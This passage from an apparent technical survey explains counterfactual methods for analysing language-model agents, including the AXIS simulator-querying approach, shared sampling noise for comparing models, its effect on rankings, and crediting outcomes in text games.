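where R is the failure rate on new cases and δ is the accepted risk that the calibration cases were misleading. It covers the average over cases like those used for calibration, so it does not promise success for any particular question or for a new type of request. It also does not identify which report in the set is the adequate one, and a language model decides what counts as adequate. If no thresholds pass, the method returns no set. Some of the tests used ε = 0.5, which allows half of the sets to fail.

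For a text game, one could collect calibration cases by replaying saved games with the same seeds. The network experiments involve one request, one configuration and one report, and the researchers leave multi-turn interactions to future work. The summary of *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, also mentions drone navigation tests.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

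*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method in which a language model chooses which alternatives to try and then writes the explanation. The experiments use a driving simulator, and a typical question is why a car changed lanes. The model can add or remove a vehicle, look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time, or test what would happen if it did something else. After each simulation, the model receives the result as text and writes a provisional explanation. It can make up to ten queries before it writes the final version.

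In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the observed car and slows down to turn, so the observed car changes lanes. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that the other car had created space for the manoeuvre. With it, the model correctly explained that the observed car was avoiding the obstruction.

The researchers tested five models on ten scenarios. Claude 3.5 compared the explanations with an expert's and scored their correctness from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the model alone, then the figure for the model with AXIS.

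| Model | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.27, 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 |

Without an explanation, Claude's accuracy was 0.56 in predicting the goal and 0.53 in predicting the action. Several explanations therefore made its predictions worse.

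The gains in correctness are probably too high, because the table uses the best AXIS explanation from all rounds, selected by its scores for correctness and preference, while the model alone had only one attempt. If five equally good explanations received scores that varied at random, picking the highest would raise the average by 1.16 standard deviations. Selection affects the gains in goal accuracy less because it didn't use accuracy, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.1.

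The models did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally, because none of their questions covered what would happen if a car broke the rules. The models also struggled with hidden vehicles. The study had no human participants, and Gyevnár and colleagues name human evaluation and tests in other domains as future work.

### What carries over to text games

The method in the preprint by Gyevnár and colleagues (2025) requires only a simulator that can force an action and continue from a chosen state. A text-based game with save and reload meets this requirement, and its output is already text. No published study appears to have had a language model query a text-based game this way.

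In a menu game, it is easy to find out what would happen after another action by choosing a different option. Removing an object, such as the bear, is harder in MACHIAVELLI because its scenes are fixed text and someone would have to write new ones. TextWorld can generate a new game without a given object.

Answering a question about a style of play, such as "What if the agent had been bolder throughout?", requires a whole new strategy. *TalkToAgent* (2025) answers such questions about industrial control by having a language model write the new strategy as code. The code sometimes didn't do what the user had asked, so a text-game version should show the user the simulated moves along with the explanation.

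### Two agents in the same saved scene

We can also load the saved bear scene and let another model choose. In Pona and colleagues' notation, the state includes the model's parameters, so swapping models changes the situation even though the text stays the same. Both agents see the same menu, where option 2 means hiding, so the main objection to reusing token noise, that a number can change its meaning, does not apply to this first choice.

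The simplest comparison samples each agent independently. If one faces the lion with probability 0.4 and the other with 0.5, detecting the difference takes about 385 runs per agent. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, instead give both models the same sampling noise. If R_A and R_B are the two agents' results, then

Var_independent(R_A − R_B) = Var_shared(R_A − R_B) + 2 Cov_shared(R_A, R_B)

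Sharing noise therefore reduces the number of samples needed whenever the results are positively correlated. Suppose the only options are to face the lion or run, and the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability. Whenever the first agent faces the lion, the second does too, so the probability that both face it is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the variance of the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.09. By the same approximation as before, about 71 pairs of runs are enough.

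Shared noise is most useful for longer outputs, because the softmax already gives the exact probabilities of one-token answers.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. They needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with independent noise to estimate the difference in accuracy with an error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but disappeared for very different ones because their results were no longer correlated. The method therefore suits comparisons between two versions of the same agent, such as before and after further training.

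Beckers accepts that shared noise can save samples in such comparisons, but leaves counterfactuals about a model's parameters to future work.

### When shared noise changes the ranking

Sharing noise between two agents does not change the expected difference between their average scores, but it can change how often one beats the other. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The table gives each model's probability of giving the better answer and its average win rate against the others.

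| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Wins, independent noise | Wins, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with independent noise, but with shared noise the order is model 1, model 3, model 2. That order matches the models' average success rates (0.700, 0.695 and 0.690), which suggests that chance wins distorted the independent-noise ranking.

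The same effect appeared with real models. GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from chat users, with ten random seeds per question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself under independent noise, but ranked first alone under shared noise. Comparing game agents by average score and harm rate avoids the problem, because the expected values of these measures are the same whether the noise is shared or independent.

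### Comparing what the choices mean

A comparison by category measures how often each agent is cautious. If one agent is cautious with the bear 80% of the time and the other 60%, the difference is 20 percentage points. Like abstract counterfactuals, this works for closed models and ignores differences in wording. Researchers should sort both agents' actions into the same categories without knowing which agent produced them.

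Given that the first agent was cautious, the formula for abstract counterfactuals gives a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 that the second would have been cautious too. This assumes that both agents share the random draw that determines caution, which may be reasonable for two versions of one model. Unrelated models share no such draw, so it is better to report only the 20-point difference.

### Different vocabularies and long reasoning

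Two models can share token noise only if they share a vocabulary. If one model has a token for "hide" and another builds the word from two tokens, the noise for "hide" has no counterpart in the second model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to write one character at a time, but warn that the approximations involved might change the models' relative performance.

Two other papers offer possible tools for this. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts a model that generates tokens into one that generates bytes. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) reduces different models to the largest vocabulary they have in common. Both methods still need the models' next-token probabilities.

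When agents reason before acting, shared noise can become misaligned with the text, as it does in replay. Corvelo Benz and colleagues still report similar savings on mathematics and programming tasks, which need longer answers than a multiple-choice test, so sharing noise can help despite some divergence. This benefit is untested over dozens of moves with pages of reasoning. Sharing the game's noise still helps in that case, because both agents get the same dice rolls for as long as their plays remain comparable.

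### Who plays on after the choice

The value of an action depends on what the agent does next. Suppose agent A always hides from the bear and agent B always faces it. We can force each agent to take either action, with these invented average scores.

| Agent that plays on | After hiding | After facing the bear |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 14 |
| B | 11 | 20 |

B's plays earn 20 points and A's earn 11, a difference of 9. If A had faced the bear, it would have gained 3 points, so we might credit 3 points to the choice to face the bear and 6 to B's better play afterwards. But if B had hidden, it would have scored 9 points fewer, so we might instead credit the whole difference to the choice. Averaging these two splits, as the Shapley value does, gives 6 points to the choice and 3 to the later play. When handing a saved game to the other agent, one should remove the first agent's reasoning from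 the prompt, or the second may follow a plan it would not have made.
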